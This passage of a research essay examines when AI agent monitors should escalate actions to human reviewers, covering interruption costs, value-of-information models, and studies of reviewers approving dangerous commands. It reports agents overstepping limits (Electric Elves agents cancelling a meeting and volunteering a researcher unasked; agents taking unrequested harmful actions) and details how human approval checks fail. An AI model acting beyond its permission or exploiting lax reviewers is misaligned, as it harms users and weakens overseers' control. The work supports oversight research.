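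W(t) = [c + f(t)] · g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) · [−g′(s)] ds

The first term covers a person who is still busy at the limit and so faces both the delay and the interruption. The second covers a person who becomes free earlier, at some time s, and faces only the delay.

In the simplest case, the person becomes free at a constant rate λ. Waiting a little longer is then worthwhile as long as the extra loss from delay, f′(t), is smaller than the expected saving from avoiding the interruption, λc.

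Suppose a message loses $0.50 for each minute it is delayed and an interruption costs $4. If busy spells last ten minutes on average, λ is 0.1 per minute and λc is $0.40 per minute. The software should interrupt immediately, because waiting for the person to become free would cost $5 on average. If busy spells last 43 seconds on average, λc is about $5.60 per minute and waiting costs only about $0.36, so the software should wait.

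A limit doesn't help in either example, because the comparison has the same result at every moment. It helps when the loss suddenly speeds up, as it does shortly before a meeting. It can also help when someone who has been busy for a long time becomes less likely to be free soon.

### How long people take to get back to work

Researchers have also measured how much interruptions delay people. For *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (2006), Iqbal and Bailey interrupted 12 people as they edited videos, planned routes and corrected documents. During each interruption, people spent about 20 seconds deciding on a stock trade. The researchers measured how long people then took to make their first move in the original task, and trained a model to predict whether that delay would be short, medium or long.

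They tested the model on 12 new people doing different tasks. The typical delays were about 0.5, 1.0 and 1.7 seconds when the model predicted low, medium and high costs. It chose the right category 53% of the time, down from 63% on the original tasks. All of these interruptions came at breaks between subtasks. In earlier studies they cite, people interrupted at random moments took up to 30% longer to resume and made up to twice as many errors as people interrupted at such breaks.

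Delays in ordinary office work are far longer. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer activity of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After an email alert, people spent an average of 9.5 minutes on email and other diversions before returning to any of the applications they had left. Those who had responded to the alert immediately then took another 16.5 minutes to resume their earlier work. After 27% of alerts, people stayed away for more than two hours from the window they had just been using.

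The 26-minute total is roughly a thousand times as long as the laboratory delays. The laboratory participants had one task to return to and were told to resume it quickly, whereas the office workers could do whatever they liked, and some of what they did was presumably useful. The alerts may not have caused much of the delay, because people who opened their email later, probably on their own initiative, took almost as long to resume their work.

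This uncertainty matters for the branch deletion, where allowing the command had an expected loss of 12 minutes and blocking it 9.8. If asking takes up 26 minutes instead of one, it is the worst of the three options, even with a perfect reviewer.

Reviewers may also lose more time to an interruption when they review more carefully. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports three experiments in which people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. Checking which branches a command will delete is more demanding than glancing at the command and clicking "approve", so a careful reviewer probably spends longer getting back to their own work as well as longer on the review.

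### Actions on hold and actions already running

An action on hold can't do any harm, and the delay usually wastes only the agent's time, whereas an email loses value while it waits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies ways of controlling agents, and only one of them, approval at run time, pauses the agent for a person's decision.

The probability of harm therefore affects whether to ask the reviewer, but not how urgently. If an idle agent costs $0.10 a minute and the reviewer will check the queue in 20 minutes anyway, an immediate alert saves $2. That doesn't justify a $4 interruption, even if the held action would delete an entire database. There are exceptions, such as a repair to a website that is already down, where holding the action prolongs the damage.

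*When Should AI Agents Ask?* treats the burdens of notifying a person, answering, and delay separately, and lets an agent work on other parts of its task while it waits for an answer. The paper shows that such an agent can be better off asking earlier, since the person may answer before the agent runs out of other work. For a monitor, this suggests queuing a request as soon as the agent can foresee needing an answer, and interrupting the person later.

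If the monitor notices a problem only after an action has started, harm can build up before anyone responds. Suppose an agent is copying customer records to an outside server, and there is a 2% chance that the transfer is harmful. If a harmful transfer does $200 of damage a minute, the expected loss is $4 a minute. In Iqbal and Horvitz's office study, people took an average of five minutes to switch to Outlook after an email alert. If a reviewer took that long to look, the expected loss by then would be $20.

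For agents already running, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long the person takes to acknowledge an alert, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. It's usually better to pause the action before asking. But some actions are dangerous to pause. For example, leaving a database change half-finished may be worse than finishing it or never starting.

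| Situation | Loss during the wait | When to alert the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Action on hold, agent has other work | Little or none | At the next break, together with other requests |
| Action on hold, agent idle | The agent's time | When the reviewer is free, or at a set limit |
| Action on hold, deadline approaching | Small at first, then large | Before the deadline |
| Action running, safe to pause | Harm until the pause | After pausing, as for an action on hold |
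| Action running, unsafe to pause | Harm until someone steps in | Immediately |

Requests are easiest to batch when they don't depend on each other, as when an agent asks to delete three unrelated folders. If the reviewer's answer to one request would change what the agent does next, the later requests in the batch may concern actions the agent will never take.

It may also be harder to tell whether a reviewer is busy than it was with email. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work, and 11 said they switched to other work while they waited. One couldn't tell whether a task would take "five seconds, or like an hour." A request causes little disruption when someone is already watching the agent. Someone who has switched to other work may still be partly watching it, so Pu and colleagues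 suggest that the usual account of interruption, in which a person leaves one task and later resumes it, may not fit.

### What these prices leave out

All of these calculations price the disturbance to the person's other work. They also assume that whoever reads the alert then acts well on it. The assumption is explicit in the 1999 paper's general formula for the expected cost of delayed action, from which the simpler cost of delayed review comes:

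ECDA = max_A Σ u(A,Hⱼ,t₀) · p(Hⱼ|E) − max_A Σ u(A,Hⱼ,t) · p(Hⱼ|E)

Here u(A,Hⱼ,t) is the utility of taking action A at time t if the world is in state Hⱼ. The "max" means the person chooses the best action, whether they learn the news now or later. Delay matters only because the best action has lower utility by then. The Notification Platform allowed for alerts that never reached the person, but not for people who read an alert and responded badly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* also assumes that every answer is correct, to study timing separately from reliability.

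Suppose one reviewer spends two minutes checking which branches a command will delete, and another approves it in two seconds without reading it. The second reviewer scores better on every measure in this section, because the agent waits less and the reviewer's own work is disrupted less. These measures don't include the loss if the command deletes a colleague's unfinished work.

A related problem with bounded deferral is that a message that reaches its limit interrupts someone who is still busy. An email only disturbs them, but a busy reviewer asked about an escalated action may also give a worse answer. Urgent requests have the shortest limits, so they are the most likely to arrive at a bad moment. A monitor can avoid this by blocking the action at the limit instead of demanding an answer, but this incurs a loss of B if the action was harmless.

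## Agents that weigh a question against a person's attention

### When the agent takes the decision back

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California learned what can go wrong when an agent stops waiting for an answer and decides for itself. The group's system, Electric Elves, gave each of ten colleagues a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule its user's meetings, order lunch, and volunteer the user to give a talk. The user usually knew better than Friday whether they would make it to a meeting, but every question interrupted them, so Friday couldn't keep asking.

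Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) report in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that the first version of Friday learned from users' past choices when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its best guess. One Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied in time. Another volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

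The time limit did not depend on how bad Friday's guess might be. A monitor that lets a held deletion run after five minutes without a reply would have the same flaw.

The researchers replaced the fixed limit with what they called a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handing a decision over, taking it back, and buying more time. The simplest one asks the user and takes the decision back at time T. If the quality of each party's decision stays constant, its expected utility is:

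EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [V(user) − W(t)] dt + (1 − R) · [V(agent) − W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, R is the probability that the user replies by time T, W(t) is the value lost by waiting until time t, and V is the expected value of each party's decision. The first term covers replies that arrive by time T, and the second covers the case where none does.

Users at their desks took five minutes on average to reply, and users on a handheld device took an hour. The other figures here are invented. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 4. Waiting loses nothing until the meeting starts and 5 a minute after that. Friday asks ten minutes before the start and makes the decision itself if no reply has come by then. If a user who hasn't yet replied is equally likely to do so at any moment, someone at their desk replies in time 86% of the time, and the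 strategy is worth about 9.2. On a handheld the figure is 15%, and the strategy is worth 4.9, not much more than Friday deciding alone. Friday should not wait past the start, because even a user at their desk would take another five minutes on average, which would lose 25 to improve the decision by 6.

Friday could also postpone the meeting to give the person more time to answer. If a 15-minute delay carries a penalty of 2, postponing is worthwhile for someone at their desk, who will probably answer within that time, but not for someone on a handheld, who probably won't.

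In the final system, Friday planned such sequences in advance and could not postpone a meeting more than three times. Users could forbid it to act alone in some situations, such as the last five minutes before a meeting. Over seven months, the agents tracked nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings rescheduled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes on their own.

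The general model allows for a user who decides badly, but in the working system Scerri and colleagues assumed that any reply was correct. So if a user asked for 15 more minutes, Friday planned as though the user would arrive in 15 minutes.

### The value of an alert

Electric Elves had a few decisions a day to ask about, while a commander following a battle can receive thousands of reports an hour. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, by Wilkins, Lee and Berry, describes software from the research institute SRI International that monitored teams of soldiers, vehicles and robots and alerted a commander when events threatened the plan.

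They distinguished the value of information, which is how much it helps someone make a decision, from the value of an alert, which also includes the benefits and drawbacks of drawing the person's attention to it now. Even important news may not justify an alert if the commander is dealing with something more urgent. But it may be worth alerting the commander to old news that they seem to have forgotten if they are about to make a decision that depends on it.

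Wilkins and colleagues used rules to sort the alerts into four levels of priority, rather than trying to put numbers on these values. Much of the relevant knowledge existed only in experts' heads, and the researchers thought precise results from an inaccurate model could give false confidence.

The software gave an alert less value if the commander had already seen a similar one. After warning that one friendly unit might fire on another, it did not warn of the same risk again for 120 seconds. After 12 minutes, it no longer counted an earlier alert as remembered. It did not account for whether the commander read the fiftieth alert as carefully as the first.

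In a simulated 90-minute battle with more than 45,000 events, the battalion commander's software issued 73 alerts, or one every 74 seconds. The researchers and their military experts judged that fewer than 10% of the alerts were unwanted. For comparison, they cited a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. But they had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would make someone perform worse or switch the software off.

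### Pricing a language model's questions

Both of these systems relied on models that people had built for one kind of work. A language model can estimate the probabilities itself, so the calculation can extend to ordinary requests. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for agents that can either ask the user a question or act on what they already know.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a T-shirt. The agent considers what the user might want, θ, and assigns each possibility a probability b(θ). If it acted now, it would choose the action a with the highest expected utility:

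V(b) = max_a Σ b(θ) · U(θ,a)

The agent then considers a question x. For each possible answer y, it estimates the probability of that answer and what its beliefs would become, b_y. The value of the question is the expected improvement in the decision:

VoI(x) = Σ p(y|x,b) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Finally, it subtracts c, the burden the question places on the user. If any question has a positive net value, the agent asks the best one and repeats the calculation; otherwise, it acts.

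For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the user wants a medium shirt and a 40% chance that they want a large. If the right size is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, buying a medium without asking has an expected value of 0.6. Knowing the size would raise that to 1, so asking is worth 0.4 minus c. The agent may be even less certain about colour, but if the shop sells the shirt only in blue and the user will take any colour, the answer to a question about colour is worth nothing. An agent that asked whenever it was uncertain would still ask that question.

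Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the agent guessed which of 100 animals someone had in mind. In the second, it diagnosed one of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In the other two, it chose the flight a traveller would prefer, given their earlier choices, and shopped from requests with details removed. When every question carried the same penalty, the agent kept asking about a patient for several rounds after a rule based on confidence would have stopped.

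The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each question penalty. On the combined animal and medical tasks, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, Gemini scored 5.01 with the method and 3.65 with the best alternative.

It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for the best alternative. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. If its estimates are accurate, an agent that asks only when the net value is positive should on average do at least as well as one that never asks, so Gemini probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

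Dong and colleagues also assumed a value for c, the burden a question places on the user, and kept it the same for every question. They describe this as a simplification and leave better models of mental effort to later work.

### Capping the number of questions

A designer who doesn't trust these estimates can instead limit how many questions the agent asks. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compared such limits with other policies, using eight models in customer service for retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. A language model played the customer and revealed details only when the agent asked.

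They measured the burden on the customer as:

attention cost = Σ (1 + e + w)

The sum runs over the agent's questions. For each question, e is the effort it takes to read and w is how avoidable it was, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable, because the agent could look it up. Another model assigned the scores. Two people then compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, and when they expressed a preference, they found the one with the higher sum more tiring 75% of the time.

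Without a cap, agents asked 2.84 questions per conversation. Caps saved a lot of attention:

| Cap | Cut in attention cost | Share of task reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The results in the last column are less favorable because agents that never asked a question still earned roughly 72% of the full reward. Limiting agents to one question lost about half of the reward that asking had added.

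A cap on questions also implies how much reward a user would give up to save attention, much as a hand-set threshold implies a ratio of harms. Questions after the third added only 1.8 points of reward, on a 100-point scale, per unit of attention. A cap of three therefore makes sense for users who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention, while other users should let the agent keep asking.

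The best cap also depends on the model. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. With a penalty of three points per unit, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their own version of Dong and colleagues' method. In customer service, it demanded slightly more attention than letting agents ask freely (30.7 compared with 29.5 on their scale), and the reward was two points lower. Telling the agent to ask sparingly worked better, reducing the demand on attention by 16%.

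### Whether a budget beats a price

That result is weak evidence against weighing questions against a person's attention, because this version of the method differed from the formula in important ways. It scored a question by how much the answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, so it could assign value to a question whose answer would not affect the outcome. It reviewed only clarifying questions and let suggestions and confirmations through. In three of the four domains, it also sent a rejected question to the customer if the agent had already revised it twice.

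The researchers also ran a stricter version on three GPT models, reviewing every optional question and enforcing every refusal. The number of questions fell from 3.40 to 1.73 or 0.44, depending on the threshold. Weighing questions against a person's attention can therefore reduce interruptions if the software enforces the result. But these agents earned 3 to 4.2 points less than capped agents that used the same amount of attention.

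In a further test, agents with the same cap asked roughly the same number of questions with and without the pricing method. Agents using the method asked less valuable questions and earned 4.6 points less for the same amount of attention. The models apparently chose better questions when they knew how many they had left than when they scored each candidate. This is evidence against the scores, which in the original test did not correlate with the judged value of the questions the method approved.

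If the scores are accurate, subtracting a penalty for each question should work better than capping the number of questions. Suppose that five questions would each gain 4 points in one conversation, and that no question would gain anything in another. If the penalty for bothering the customer is 3 points per question, an agent that asks only when the gain exceeds the penalty will ask all five questions in the first conversation and none in the second, for a net gain of 5 points. An agent limited to two questions per conversation gains at most 2 points net in the first and may waste two questions in the second.

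A cap limits the burden even when the scores are badly wrong, but it also rules out further questions, however much depends on them. Once they reached the cap, Zhang and colleagues' agents continued with reasonable defaults, which is usually tolerable when buying shoes. A monitor that has used up its cap must allow or block the next action without asking, even if that action could delete a database.

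These caps also didn't count the exchanges most like escalation, which were identity checks and confirmations required by the company's rules. When agents could ask freely, 76% of the questions that did count were clarifications and only 5% were confirmations. We can therefore infer little from the savings about what would happen if a company capped requests for approval.

Agents can also save attention by checking what they already know. Zhang and colleagues added a step that compared each proposed question with a record of the customer's earlier answers. This reduced the attention used by a further 13% with little loss of reward. Without the record, the same step reduced the reward even when the amount of attention used was equal. Even with the record, the reviewing model in the shopping tasks sometimes mistook options listed on a product page for the customer's preferences.

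### Answers that arrive too late

All these policies decide whether to ask, but an answer can also lose value as the agent works. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points as the agent worked. They chose these points based on the number of actions an agent took with the full instructions.

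Their model of the problem is simple. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depended on the missing information, the value of the answer at that time is at most:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · [1 − C(t)]

An agent that misunderstands the goal may waste nearly all its work, while one that doesn't know which file to use may still complete other steps correctly. The value of learning the goal should therefore fall faster as the agent works than the value of learning which file to use.

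The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks that required using various software tools and on repairs to real code.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | At the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Data source, tool use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
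| Goal, code repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Data source, code repair | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. In code repair, the answer still helped at 90%. This contradicts the claim in Gulati and colleagues' summary that an answer in the second half of a task is worse than none.

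Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and the first and last columns may include up to four more. Some of the differences are clearly noise, since getting information late shouldn't be better than having it from the start. In a third set of tasks, based on office work, agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing made little difference.

Gulati and colleagues also recorded when models asked questions without being prompted, using 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three. These sessions used the office tasks, so it's unclear whether asking earlier would have helped much.

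The timing of an escalation is less flexible, because the request comes just before a particular action. If an agent has spent an hour sorting branches and asks what "clean up" meant just before deleting them, it is asking late, but the answer can still save the branches. The answer loses most of its value only when the delete command runs.

### Facts that change the decision

Agents may also choose a good time to ask but ask about the wrong thing. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, each customer had about seven unstated requirements, and agents that could ask freely discovered only 31% of them. Failing to ask necessary questions was a bigger problem in these tasks than asking unnecessary ones.

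Some missing facts don't matter, though. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks, to test whether agents ask for the facts that do. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and a simulated person knows several further facts about the day. An optimisation program calculates how much each fact matters:

regret(h) = min_x max {loss of plan x if h is false, loss of plan x if h is true}

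The regret is the worst loss from the safest plan the agent could make without knowing whether fact h holds. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask.

Not knowing a fact causes no regret if the fact wouldn't change the agent's decision, even if it is bad news. In one task, the agent plans a blend of ingredients for candy. The day's true price for glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price. The agent should ask about the price of maltose instead, because the true price changes the best blend.

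Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with similar ones that changed nothing. In a task about driving passengers, one vehicle must return by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and another by 10:40, which doesn't. An agent that understands the problem should find the important facts much more often than the similar ones.

The three models that regularly asked questions found 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of their irrelevant counterparts. This small preference for facts that mattered disappeared in a set of 17 larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on those tasks and found only 37% of the facts that mattered.

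Before any feedback, 58–98% of the four models' plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when the models had all the facts. Better planning alone would not have fixed this, because the models lacked information they needed to ask for.

An agent that judges one question at a time can also miss facts that matter only in combination. In the driving task, not knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride causes no regret for an agent that knows only the records, but a regret of 0.141 for one that knows all the other facts. Dong and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, so it could decide not to ask about such a fact.

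### Answers that are right by construction

Most of the recent evidence comes from simulated users who have the missing fact. For their timing tests, Gulati and colleagues inserted the correct information themselves, without a user. An answer could arrive too late or fail to help, but it was never a careless guess.

The result can also depend on how the simulated user behaves. With a cap of one question, checking GPT-6 Astra's questions against the customer's earlier answers raised its reward by 11.7 points when simulated customers revealed only what it asked for. Under the original instructions for the simulated customers, the same check lowered its reward by 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues don't know which customers are more realistic.

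Tang and colleagues compared simulated users with 19 people, who took part in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The people weren't experts in the tasks, so the researchers gave them the facts and a check of each plan, which meant they didn't have to find the truth for themselves.

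None of these experiments measures whether a person catches a harmful action. The customers only had to say what they wanted, not check whether a command was safe.

Dong and colleagues' formula could account for a reviewer's mistakes, because it depends on how likely each answer is when the action is harmful and when it is harmless. A reviewer who approves everything gives the same answer in both cases, so the answer is worth nothing.

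An agent that asks only for information can ignore a useless answer and lose just the time it spent asking. But escalation gives the reviewer the decision, so it was the worst option for the branch deletion when the reviewer approved everything.

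## What happens to people who are asked to approve many actions

Few reviewers approve everything, but the testers in one Anthropic study came close. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, where they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

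The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and rejected only six of the 116 it allowed, so they caught about 15% of what the monitor blocked and about 5% of what it missed. If they had reviewed everything the monitor allowed, the total caught would have risen from 937 to 943. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will catch what the monitor misses, although 116 commands is a fairly small sample.

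The testers had little reason to care about the files in an unfamiliar test environment. Developers might look harder at a command that could destroy their own work, or less closely because the setting is familiar. Anthropic was also testing a product it was about to make the default. Its announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the same testers rejected. Someone who rejected 3% of all prompts at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, so without that share it's hard to tell how much of the 13.6% reflects judgement.

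Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the monitor. But users chose which mode to work in, and a language model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the result of the planted command test.

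### How much of the problem is fatigue

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed about the same.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people and don't measure how one person's attention changed over the session. Anthropic hasn't said whether it randomised the command's position. If it planted the command after a fixed time instead, testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have seen more of them by then, and the late group would contain more of the careless testers. The rate would then fall with the number of prompts even if nobody's attention had changed.

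Even if the decline is entirely real, it accounts for the smaller part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Limiting the number of requests can preserve people's initial scrutiny, but reviewers who stayed as careful as these testers were at the start would still miss most dangerous commands.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. These numbers are almost useless as evidence that people have stopped reading the prompts, though they are often used that way.

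Two numbers describe how well a reviewer judges. The hit rate, h, is the share of harmful escalated actions that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate, f, is the share of harmless ones that the reviewer rejects. If a share q of the requests are harmful, then:

approval rate = q(1 − h) + (1 − q)(1 − f)

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and a reviewer rejects 3% of the harmless ones. A reviewer who catches every harmful action approves 96.9% of requests, and one who catches none approves 97.0%. These approval rates are too close to show which reviewer is which. In both cases, almost all the rejected actions are harmless, presumably rejected because the user wanted something done differently.

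Even a careful person would reject plans more often than commands, because a plan contains many choices a user might dislike, whereas a single command usually follows from a plan the user has already accepted. The much higher rejection rate for plans therefore doesn't show that users approve commands carelessly either.

The steps users take to avoid prompts are more informative. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has practically the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

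A user who switches off hundreds of approval questions may be right about most of them, since even a perfect reviewer isn't worth consulting when q is low enough. The danger is that a broad rule also lets through the few commands with a much higher q.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who read code carefully don't seem to read commands much more carefully than others do.

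Knowing about the risks didn't make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

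For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

### Reviewers who knew they were looking for trouble

People catch far more dangerous commands when spotting danger is the whole task. In a browser game by Alex Wauters, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs, in which about 34% of the commands were threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the machine. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that the company described as clearly dangerous. The commands and the people differed, but ignorance seems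 unlikely to explain most of the gap, since many people can recognise a dangerous command if they are looking for one.

Players still missed less obvious dangers, including 35% of commands that exceeded the task's scope, such as those that read stored passwords for a cloud service. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time. The name sounds harmless, but the command ran a script that sent data to an outside server, and the game displayed that script just above the prompt. Players also rejected many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output that the computer could regenerate. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

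Better information about an action can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows the agent filled it with raw invoices several steps earlier.

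Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the harmful requests. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43%, and those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 33%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the log, rearranged to state the action's overall consequence, and approved 24%. The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 points has a plausible range from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. The overall improvement over the short description is much clearer, though rejections of harmless requests rose slightly, from 8% to 14%.

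Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry each supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve or reject each action let through 40% of the ones that overreached. Most of these actions were presumptuous rather than disastrous. For example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 7 of the 34 let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

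| Test | Reviewers | Share of requests that were harmful or unauthorised | Share of those that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players in over 40,000 runs | About 34% | About 66% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 non-developers | 39% | 60% |

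Anthropic's figure is the lowest by a wide margin, and its test was the only one in which nearly every request was harmless, which is also the most realistic feature of any of these tests. But the table can't show that the rarity of harmful requests caused the difference, because the tasks, the people and their instructions also varied. Isolating the effect of rarity requires experiments that changed one thing at a time, most of which predate AI agents.

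### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators seemed to miss more signals the longer they watched. Norman Mackworth tested this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, once a second, and pressed a key on the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26–28% in each half-hour after that.

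When people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, they did about as well in later spells as in their first. Telling people after each jump whether they had caught it also helped, so exhaustion alone didn't explain the decline.

Mackworth's volunteers could miss a signal by looking away for a second, while a permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. A reviewer can therefore take a break without missing anything, though this causes a delay. But a tired reviewer can also get rid of the prompt with one click.

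Wauters's players became more accurate over their first few commands and less accurate towards the end. As he notes, time was running out by then, so the later errors may reflect haste. The same ambiguity affects any job where people must clear a queue before going home.

### Repeated warnings

Even alert people can pay little attention to a familiar message. This is habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps appearing, and it sets in fast. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people viewing security warnings and found a large drop in visual processing at the second exposure. In a study described in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent looking at a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures.

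Some of the same researchers ran a longer study, *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), in which participants returned to the scanner each day of a working week. Their attention to the warnings declined over the week but recovered at least partly overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people heeded permission warnings less and less. Adherence fell much more slowly when the warnings' appearance kept changing, and it remained high at the end. According to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), people heeded the changing warnings 20% more of the time.

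A night's rest helps somewhat, and a new design helps more. Either could make a reviewer look at a request again, but looking isn't enough if the danger lies outside the request, as it did with report.csv. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of an agent that proposes the same command, to clean up and rebuild a program, in two different workspaces. The reviewer needs to know what the command will do in this workspace, and a new border or colour doesn't show that.

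Reviewers' behaviour can also drift over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents in public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

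Yu and colleagues think habituation is the likeliest explanation, mainly because approvals rose as comments fell, which suggests people were checking less, not just trusting more. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, which weakens that argument. The companies updated the agents during the study, and reviewers may have learned which tasks to give them. Experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is evidence that improving software doesn't explain the whole change. Without an independent measure of the code's quality, though, it's impossible to tell how much of the change was a mistake.

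### Rare dangers

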